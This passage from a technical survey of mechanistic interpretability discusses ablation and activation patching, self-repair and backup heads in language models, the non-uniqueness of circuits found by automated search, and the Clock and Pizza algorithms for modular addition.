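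*Mean ablation* replaces the component's value with its average, 5 in this example, over a set of reference inputs, so it removes only what varies across those inputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) preferred it in *Interpretability in the Wild* because zero ablation gave noisy results. They were studying how a model handles names, so they averaged over sentences with the same grammar but unrelated names, which removed the information about names and kept the grammar.

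*Resampling ablation* replaces a component's value with the value it had on another input, often one picked at random. An average can be a value that the component never produces, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that zeros and averages both take a model too far from activations that could actually occur. A resampled value is one that the component did produce, though it may not fit with the other activations in the run.

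In *patching*, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe how to find where a model represents the landmark in "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. See how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. (These scores are called *logits*, and the model converts them into probabilities.)
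4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift towards "Paris" means the component carries information about the landmark. A component that encodes only that the text is English has much the same activation on both prompts, so patching it does nothing. To find that component, one could patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead. A patch that has no effect therefore shows only that the component is unimportant to the difference between the two prompts.

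### Which direction to patch in

The Colosseum prompt is the "clean" prompt and the Louvre prompt is the "corrupted" one. *Noising* copies a corrupted value into the clean run. If the model stops answering "Rome", the clean value was necessary to maintain that answer. *Denoising* copies a clean value into the corrupted run. If the model starts answering "Rome", the clean value was sufficient to restore that answer.

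The two tests can disagree. Suppose a component C produces the answer and depends on two earlier components, A and B.

| Arrangement | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | The answer is lost | No change |
| C needs only one of them | No change | The answer returns |

When component C depends on both A and B, restoring only A in a corrupted run (denoising) has no effect because B is still corrupted. When either A or B is enough for C, corrupting only A in a clean run (noising) has no effect because B still works. Testing one component at a time, noising therefore detects A and B only in the "and" arrangement, and denoising detects them only in the "or" arrangement.

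Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to sort the connections in a circuit. They classify a connection as "and" if only noising detects it, as "or" if only denoising does, and as an "adder" if both do, because the effects of such connections add up. In the 2019 language model GPT-2 small, the "or" connections into a component came almost entirely from attention heads with the same function, while "and" connections typically came from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that "or" arrangements are alternative ways to do one job. The sorting is approximate, because it relies on the assumption that the noising and denoising searches should find equal numbers of connections, and because the proportions of the three types changed with the search method.

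Denoising has an advantage when component A has a backup that is idle while A works. If corrupting A causes the backup to take over, noising A has no effect on the answer, so A looks unimportant. Denoising A restores the answer, but denoising the backup does not, because the backup was idle in the clean run. Denoising therefore shows which component was at work in that run, which forcing each component to a high value would not show.

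A successful denoising test can also mislead by missing components that the behaviour depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but only because its clean value already reflects the head's output and both words. Noising shows that the head and both words were also necessary.

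The choice of measure also affects the results. Researchers often record the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, because components contribute to it more or less additively. They don't contribute to probabilities as evenly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can produce false positives in denoising. The corrupted model gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit separately.

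### Direct and total effects

Ablation measures the *total effect* of changing a component, which is the change in the output when the rest of the network can change in response. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value. Since the residual stream is a sum, researchers can estimate the direct effect by calculating how much the component's own output adds to a logit.

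Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example of how a component's direct contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. An attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later components must have made up the other 0.3. This compensation is called *self-repair*.

Measuring a component's direct effect addresses preemption by holding any backup at its original value. But it is a poor measure of components that work through others. An early head might supply information that every later layer needs and still have a direct effect of nearly zero.

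Wang and colleagues devised *path patching* to separate these routes. It changes what one component sends to chosen recipients and leaves what it sends elsewhere unchanged. Researchers can use it to test whether a head affects the output directly or through another head.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that begins with Mary and John going to a shop and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They attributed the task to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

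When the researchers ablated the name movers, other heads that did not normally copy the name, called "backup name movers", began to do so. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and measured the margin between the logits of the two names. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Someone who looked only at the margin would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

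McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a larger Google DeepMind model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. This ablation usually did less damage than the layer's direct effect implied. They had expected it to do at least as much, since it might also disrupt later layers.

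McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two responses. A later attention layer often increased its support for the answer, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the word the model ranks highest, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they made up for about 70% of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups might arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout.

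They also asked whether the layer that acts in the intact network is responsible for the output, or the ones that compensate for its loss, and proposed using Halpern's work on actual causes to decide. On that approach, the layer that acts in the intact network seems to be responsible, because later layers provided extra support only in the experiment.

### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to individual heads and ordinary text. They found self-repair across several model families and sizes, but it was partial and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

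Rushing and Nanda found that one cause of self-repair involves no backup at all. Before a model reads its answer from the residual stream, it divides the stream by a measure of its size. Suppose one head contributes 2 to a word's score, everything else contributes 6, and the divisor is 4, which gives a score of 2. If the divisor stayed the same, removing the head would lower the score to 6/4, or 1.5. But removing the head also makes the stream smaller, and if the divisor falls to 3.75, the score is 1.6. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. The rescaling can distort zero ablation in particular. In the small model Pythia-160M, zeroing one head in the last attention layer could raise the correct word's score even when the head had been supporting that word.

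Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that much of the remaining compensation is also part of normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream without any ablation. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern does not explain the backup name movers. But it means that in many models a feature can appear in one layer's output and be partly gone after the next.

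In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined how compensation grows as a signal weakens. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They gradually varied the core's activation and measured how later components responded.

Their scale assigns every kind of ablation a "dose". Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. The midpoint is 4 and half the difference is 2, so replacing the activation with *v* gives a dose of (*v* − 4)/2.

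| What replaces the original activation | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the ordinary run) | 6 | 1 |
| The average of the pair | 4 | 0 |
| The value from the false statement | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

In this example, zero ablation removes the signal for "true" and also pushes the neuron past its value for "false". The size of the change varies between pairs of statements, and an experimenter who just sets the neuron to zero does not control it.

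If a backup switched on when the core failed, its contribution should stay flat as the dose fell and then rise at some point. Ahmad and colleagues instead found that contributions changed along a nearly straight line between doses of 1 and −1. They wrote this as

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose, *E* is the component's contribution to the verdict, "own" is its contribution at a dose of zero, and γ is the slope. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so they supported the verdict more as the core supported it less. The researchers call such components counterweights. One in the model Gemma-2-9B lowered the verdict's margin by 2.1 in the ordinary run and raised it by 3.9 when the core was far from its original value. A researcher who saw only its behaviour after ablation would think it a backup for the core,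 when in the ordinary run it had worked against the core's verdict.

They conclude that self-repair has one explanation, which goes further than their evidence. They studied one task in detail and chose components whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 small's task with names, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the same law. All seven were counterweights, which supports their view of the best-known backups. The measurements by Gong and colleagues also fit, since the backup heads were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers.

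### Finding backups by removing what they back up

Gong and colleagues treat backups as dormant, and prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be impossible to tell apart from an irrelevant component when components are tested one at a time. Neither has an effect when ablated alone, and their activations and influence on the output can also be identical. The difference appears only after the main components are removed.

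Their method therefore ablates each head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is no better than guessing. The result therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

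They also removed the name movers while holding the eight known backups at their original outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85, three times the drop under simple ablation. This experiment comes closer to measuring what the name movers did in the original run. However, researchers must already know the main components to use this method. Across 12 tests covering several mechanisms, its rankings agreed only weakly with a direct measure of which heads did the repairing (average correlation 0.12).

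### Comparing a group with random components

Researchers who ablate a group of components usually check that ablating random ones has a smaller effect. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared each group of interest with ten random groups from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, five heads attended to the right name just as name movers do, but they were not supporting the answer. Ablating them *raised* accuracy by 7 percentage points, while ablating random groups raised it by 2.7 points on average. Ablating a set of heads that attend to the previous word lowered accuracy by 82 points.

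The ten draws mattered because random groups varied so much. In another task, ablating the selected heads lowered accuracy by 38 points, while ablating random groups lowered it by 21 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Compared with a single random group, the selected heads could have looked either crucial or useless.

Xu also removed two sets of late heads together, which lowered accuracy on the names task by 53 points. Xu describes these heads as redundant with the earlier route, but if the routes were redundant, the model should still perform well with either one removed. Removing either route greatly reduced performance, so the results look more like an "and" arrangement, in which the model needs both.

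### From Scar to Simba

The company Goodfire demonstrated group ablation in Cammarata's essay on neurons. Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When the researchers removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

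Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts that this is a causal experiment but asks how many of the 18 neurons were needed, and whether other neurons could have had the same effect. The public account omits how Goodfire chose the size of the group and what it replaced the neurons with. Yavuz could not run a model that large and instead studied groups of 12 neurons in four smaller models. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹², or 4,096, subsets, few enough to test them all.

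Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons for their effect under zero ablation. Setting all 12 to zero lowered the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons' individual effects added up almost perfectly, and the pattern of effects carried over to rephrased questions. Zeroing the same group also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the group matters.

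Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from *other* capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly constant, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The neurons were supplying a steady signal that the model needs for such questions, but there was no sign that they carried information about Paris or any other city.

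A *content-matched control* replaces activations with values from similar inputs that have different content. A control that uses random neurons is not a substitute, because it shows only that the selected neurons matter more than most, which could be true whether their signal is steady or specific to the content.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

The other study was closer to Goodfire's example. Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, could recall nearly all the separate facts but could combine them only about half the time. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions it answered correctly by a clear enough margin.

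For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). An answer "flipped" if the patch made the model rank the intermediate answer, here "Simba", above the correct one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where patching all 12 flipped the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
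| Questions where 12 random neurons did so | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flipped "Scar" to "Simba" | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Flipped questions where two disjoint subsets each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary, and on some questions a single neuron was enough. In the cases counted in the last row, either of two non-overlapping subsets could flip the answer. A report naming only one subset would be true, but readers might wrongly infer that no other neurons could have had the same effect.

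Changing either of the two subsets switched the model's preference from "Scar" to "Simba", so the model needed both to keep preferring "Scar". If either subset had been enough on its own to support "Scar", changing the other would have left the answer in place. The switch to "Simba", however, had several sufficient causes.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Across the three models, they existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with an original margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This could be simple arithmetic. Suppose patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 4, any five neurons will flip the answer, and 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the margin is 8, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The real combined effects were close to the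 sum of the individual effects, though somewhat smaller, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted strongly. So whether a group seems unique may depend as much on how close the model was to changing its answer as on how the neurons work.

In the content-matched controls, patching in values from a *different* two-step question lowered the margin by about 85 to 92%, compared with nearly nothing in the study of capitals. These neurons therefore carried something that varied with the question. But the values were unrelated to Simba, so part of the original effect must have come from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba". In another test, Yavuz used the neurons selected for one question to patch a second question, with values from the second question's own first step. This lowered the margin by only 9 to 18%, so the groups of neurons were largely specific to their questions.

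Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the patches affected only the last position in the prompt. Yavuz chose the neurons mainly for their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz also drew just one random group per question, which Xu's results suggest is too few. The link with confidence is exploratory, because Yavuz picked the cut-off of 4 after seeing one model's results, and the confident and unconfident cases involved different questions. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margin, without checking what the model would write. The four-neuron subsets that did produce the word "Simba" in Qwen3-1.7B all shared the same two neurons. None of the experiments tested Goodfire's own 18 neurons, so it is unknown how many of them the change to "Simba" required.

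## How many circuits fit the same behaviour

Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but a search for a circuit usually covers a whole network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 connections among GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks, input and output. Any subset of these connections could be a circuit, so there are too many possible circuits to test. Researchers instead use automated searches that return a single circuit, which they often call *the* circuit for a task. Several recent studies have repeated such searches to see how much the results agree.

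### How a search selects connections

A connection runs from one component to a later component that reads its output. The best-known search method, ACDC, comes from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts with the whole network and removes connections one at a time:

1. Choose prompts that produce the behaviour, and make a corrupted version of each that lacks the information the behaviour depends on.
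2. Starting near the output, take one connection and replace the signal it carries with the signal from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the model's output probabilities are from those of the full network.
4. If the difference is below a threshold τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise keep it. Then move on to the next connection.

If *C* is the set of connections still in place and *e* is the one under test, the search removes *e* when

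KL(*p*_full ‖ *p*_*C* without *e*) < τ

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the full network less closely.

The order of testing matters because units removed earlier stay removed during later tests. Suppose that units *a* and *b* are both on and each is enough to produce the output. If the search tests *a* first, it removes *a* because the output doesn't change. It then keeps *b* because removing *b* as well would change the output. If it tests *b* first, it keeps only *a*. Both circuits meet the search's standard, but each makes an overdetermined output look as if it had a single cause.

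In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found this sensitivity in GPT-2. They ran ACDC on Wang and colleagues' task with Mary and John, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits averaged 353 connections. Only 174 connections appeared in every circuit, and 608 appeared in at least one.

Other methods assess all the connections at once. Some use gradients to estimate each connection's effect, then keep the connections with the largest effects. Others give each connection an adjustable switch and train the switches to preserve the behaviour with as few connections as possible.

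### How researchers score a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers run the network with the circuit intact and everything else ablated. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use four standard measures:

- *faithfulness*, measured here by how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full network's;
- *sufficiency*, the circuit's accuracy on the task;
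- *necessity*, measured by how badly the rest of the network performs without the circuit;
- *minimality*, the share of connections that the circuit keeps.

A circuit can do well on all four even if a very different circuit would do equally well, because none of the four compares one circuit with another.

The scores also depend on how the researcher runs the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found them highly sensitive to details of the experimental setup. For example, many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this practice with keeping only the selected connections, and found that it raised accuracy by 85 percentage points for one set of connections in the model Pythia-1.4b. A circuit can therefore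 score well because of connections that its diagram leaves out.

### Eighty-five circuits for one logic function

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 with networks trained on simple logic functions. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour without error.

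They also looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a sequence of logic gates, and found 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit on average. That makes about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs in total, all of which fit the network's behaviour perfectly. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is high when at least one input is on and low when both are off. The neuron computes OR if we read a high activation as "true", and NOR, the opposite function, if we read a low activation as "true". Under either reading, the whole circuit can still compute XOR, because we can interpret a later neuron's function to match.

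The two kinds of ambiguity affect questions of responsibility differently. People who disagree about the interpretation of one circuit can still agree on which neurons produced the output, but people who favour different circuits may not. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports an intermediate case, a toy network in which counterfactual tests helped to single out a set of neurons but gave the same score to every variant of the connections between those neurons.

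We may learn little about language models from a tiny network trained on one logic function, because language models place many demands on their components. A language model has too many possible circuits to count, but researchers can still look for very different ones that work.

### Two circuits with little in common

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289. They shared 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt when everything else was set to zero. On eight other tests, mostly of grammar, pairs of circuits shared between 5% and 11% of their connections,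 and the circuits were at least 91% accurate.

Twenty runs of the circuit search on the Mary and John task produced circuits that averaged 929 connections and almost always gave the right answer, but only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits. Removing the penalty raised that number only to 20.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a mathematical argument. If components add their contributions to the residual stream and the answer depends only on whether the total is large enough, many different subsets can be enough to produce it. Suppose a model gives an answer when the total exceeds 1, and eight components each add 0.3. Any four of them add up to 1.2, so there are 70 different minimal circuits, and each shares no components with the circuit made of the other four. But in the ordinary run all eight components contribute, and the total is 2.4. Finding 70 sufficient circuits therefore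 doesn't mean that the model used one of 70 alternative mechanisms, and a report that named only four components would leave out half of what produced the answer.

Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Their own necessity scores cast doubt on this. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If both circuits were producing the answer independently, the second should have kept accuracy high. Perhaps the 96 connections it shares with the first are essential, or perhaps it works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In either case, its success in isolation is weak evidence that it could have produced the answer by itself in the intact network.

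### A circuit with three connections

Chen and colleagues found a circuit with only three connections by examining the connections that many of their circuits shared. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head in a late layer, then to the output. On its own, this circuit picks the right name 86.7% of the time.

Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a "negative name mover", which *lowers* the score of the name it attends to, and in the intact network it attends mainly to the right name. It can produce the right answer here probably because the three-connection circuit cuts off the inputs that direct its attention, so its attention spreads evenly over the sentence. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" more, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score. If this is correct, the smallest circuit that performs the task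 relies on a head that lowers the right answer's score in the intact network, and would be a clear case of a merely sufficient circuit.

Chen and colleagues also removed these connections from the full network. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so they conclude that none of the three is indispensable. But removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. These results are puzzling if the three connections matter only as a chain, because removing one should then do as much damage as removing two.

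Another of their experiments suggests that so many circuits pass because they have to reproduce only part of the model's behaviour, and that there is less room for alternatives when they have to reproduce more of it. They used a method that trains switches, and ran it with two different goals. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections when the circuits only had to get the name right, and 34% when they had to match the full network's probabilities for every possible next word.

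### The same task with rarer words

Two circuits can also look different but work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for this by changing the input words while keeping the task the same. The model reads a list such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. The task doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the same copying procedure should work whether they are common or rare.

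They divided words into four bands by how often they occurred in the models' training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed to specialise. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more of their connections than two from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. Someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that these models have separate mechanisms for rare words.

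To test this, the researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band's circuit. If the added connections were specific to rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4b, adding a band's own connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the other models, between 81% and 96% carried over. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of a circuit's accuracy, except in the smallest model.

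In another experiment, they copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, just as it did when both prompts came from the same band. This test, which didn't depend on any of the circuits, suggests that these models represent the answer in much the same way for common and rare words.

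Circuits sometimes transferred less well. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. The difference mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. In that study too, most of the benefit of a frequency band's own connections carried over to the other bands.

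### A test with two real mechanisms

Circuits would also have appeared to transfer if the method never detected different mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, the researchers confirmed by direct ablation that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers depended on MLP blocks. They then applied the same search and transfer tests to those six models.

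| | Same rule, separate searches | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of connections in common | 79% | 21% |
| Do the connections specific to one circuit help on the other's inputs? | Yes | No |

Circuits of these sizes would share about 14% of their connections by chance. So the tests can detect two mechanisms when they are present, which makes the lack of difference between common and rare words more convincing. However, this was an easy case because the two rules used different types of component. Two mechanisms that shared most of their attention heads might be much harder to tell apart.

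Bayat Makou and colleagues consider three possible causes of the variety: instability in the search, many small circuits that perform equally well, and several independent routes in the model itself. They have direct evidence of instability and of many equivalent circuits. Their results are compatible with independent routes but don't demonstrate them.

### The same model with different settings

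The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their general logic. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts using circuit discovery to document the same model would write the same thing.

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John, and varied seven choices:

- how the search decides which connections matter;
- what replaces an ablated signal;
- how to corrupt the prompts;
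- how to score a circuit;
- how good a circuit has to be to count;
- how to word the prompts;
- which prompts to sample.

Of 15,840 combinations of options, all taken from published software, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen standard. Half of all pairs of these circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size (small, medium or large) and the layers most involved. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit concentrated in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, attributed it to a small circuit in late layers.

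The disagreement rate counts pairs of analysts, so it can be substantial even when most analysts agree. If four analysts out of five agree, 40% of the pairs still disagree. In Mahale's study, however, no statement had even a simple majority. Requiring everyone to use the same scoring method, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%.

Circuit size accounts for much of the rest. The search could return anything from 10 to 10,000 connections, and 60% of the usable circuits were at one of these two extremes. Even when a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 10,000, the two share only 0.1% of their combined connections. Nearly a fifth of all pairs combined these two sizes, so their overlap could not exceed 0.1%, however similar the underlying mechanism. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, disagreement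 fell, but 27.1% of pairs still pointed to different parts of the network. The figure for random circuits of the same sizes was higher, at 38.2%, so the search's results were not just chance.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale calls the work of Bayat Makou and colleagues the strongest objection to the study. If all the circuits do the same thing, differences between them might reflect only which of many equivalent circuits the search happened to return. Mahale therefore checked whether circuits gave right and wrong answers on the same prompts. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, when about 59.7% would be expected by chance given how often each was right. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

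κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) ≈ 0.015

Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The two studies varied different things, so both sets of results can be correct.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | How common the input words were | Seven choices in the analysis |
| What stayed the same | The search method and, for each model, its threshold | The model and the task |
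| Circuit size | 3% to 31% of connections, depending on the model | 0.03% to 31% of connections in one model |
| Overlap | 37% to 79% on average, depending on the model | 4% for the median pair |

The circuits also differed in quality. In all but the smallest Pythia model, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own inputs. Mahale's smallest circuits, a third of the total, were right on only about 51% of prompts. We should expect circuits that barely perform the task to disagree, so they are poor evidence that the task has many good explanations. Their low accuracy is good evidence that accepted settings can produce bad explanations.

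Mahale's largest circuits were about 95% accurate, yet kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time will mostly be right together, so kappa depends on whether their few mistakes coincide. Two copies of one mechanism, each damaged in a different place, might fail on different prompts even though they worked in the same way. Low kappa therefore shows that one circuit cannot be used to predict another's individual mistakes, but not that the two use different mechanisms.

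The same reasoning weakens one piece of evidence for a shared mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The experiments with added connections and copied activations are better support because they test what the differences between circuits do.

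Mahale's result is the more troubling one for someone investigating a single incident, who has one model and one behaviour and has to choose settings. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the connections found in most runs. That removes much of the noise between runs, but if every run uses the same ablation method and the same score, it doesn't remove the effect of those choices.

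### Clocks and pizzas

Each of these comparisons was between circuits in the same trained network. Separately trained networks have different weights, so they can differ more deeply. The best-understood example comes from modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza, that small networks learn for this task.

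Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour face each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. 270° + 150° is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does not store angles directly. It stores each point's coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them by multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

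A similar formula gives the sine.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead, which requires only averaging. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, and so 2 o'clock again. In general, the midpoint is

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The second factor gives the direction, which is half the sum of the angles. The first gives the distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction, so the method fails. Networks that use this method compensate by combining several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

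The score of the right answer therefore depends on the distance between the two numbers in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could determine which algorithm it learned, and that some networks used more than one in parallel.

### Different mechanisms or variants of one

One way to judge such cases is by Polger and Shapiro's criteria, which distinguish different ways of doing the same thing from differences that only make one system slightly better or worse.

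The Clock and the Pizza seem to pass this test. Both networks add numbers, the Clock by multiplying coordinates and the Pizza by averaging them. These operations produce the sum, much as a lever and a screw pull the cork in two different corkscrews. The Pizza performs worse on opposite numbers, but this follows from its method and isn't the only difference between the two networks.

Both networks put numbers on a circle and combine their angles, so at a coarse level of description they use one algorithm with two ways of carrying out a step. But that description doesn't predict what would happen if we left a network with just one circle and asked it to add opposite numbers. A researcher who wants to predict the effects of interventions therefore has a reason to treat the algorithms as different. Shapiro's worry that different realisers share only dull generalisations has some force here, since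 the most obvious thing true of both networks is that they add correctly.

The circuits for common and rare words fail the test because the differences in their connections do not amount to separate ways of copying a word. They are more like corkscrews of different colours, except that the extra connections, unlike colour, help about equally with all words.

The circuits that Chen and colleagues found are harder to classify, because a list of connections doesn't show what algorithm a circuit uses. Two circuits that share only 4% of their connections look different, and in some pairs the connections were also distributed quite differently across the layers. But two circuits could carry out the same steps through different heads, and counting shared connections could not have distinguished the Clock from the Pizza. To apply the test, someone would have to work out what each circuit computes,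 as Zhong and colleagues did for modular addition.

Xu's comparison of three language models raises the same difficulty for separately trained networks. All three have about a billion active parameters and reliably prefer "Mary" to "John". In each model, Xu ablated groups of heads with different attention patterns.

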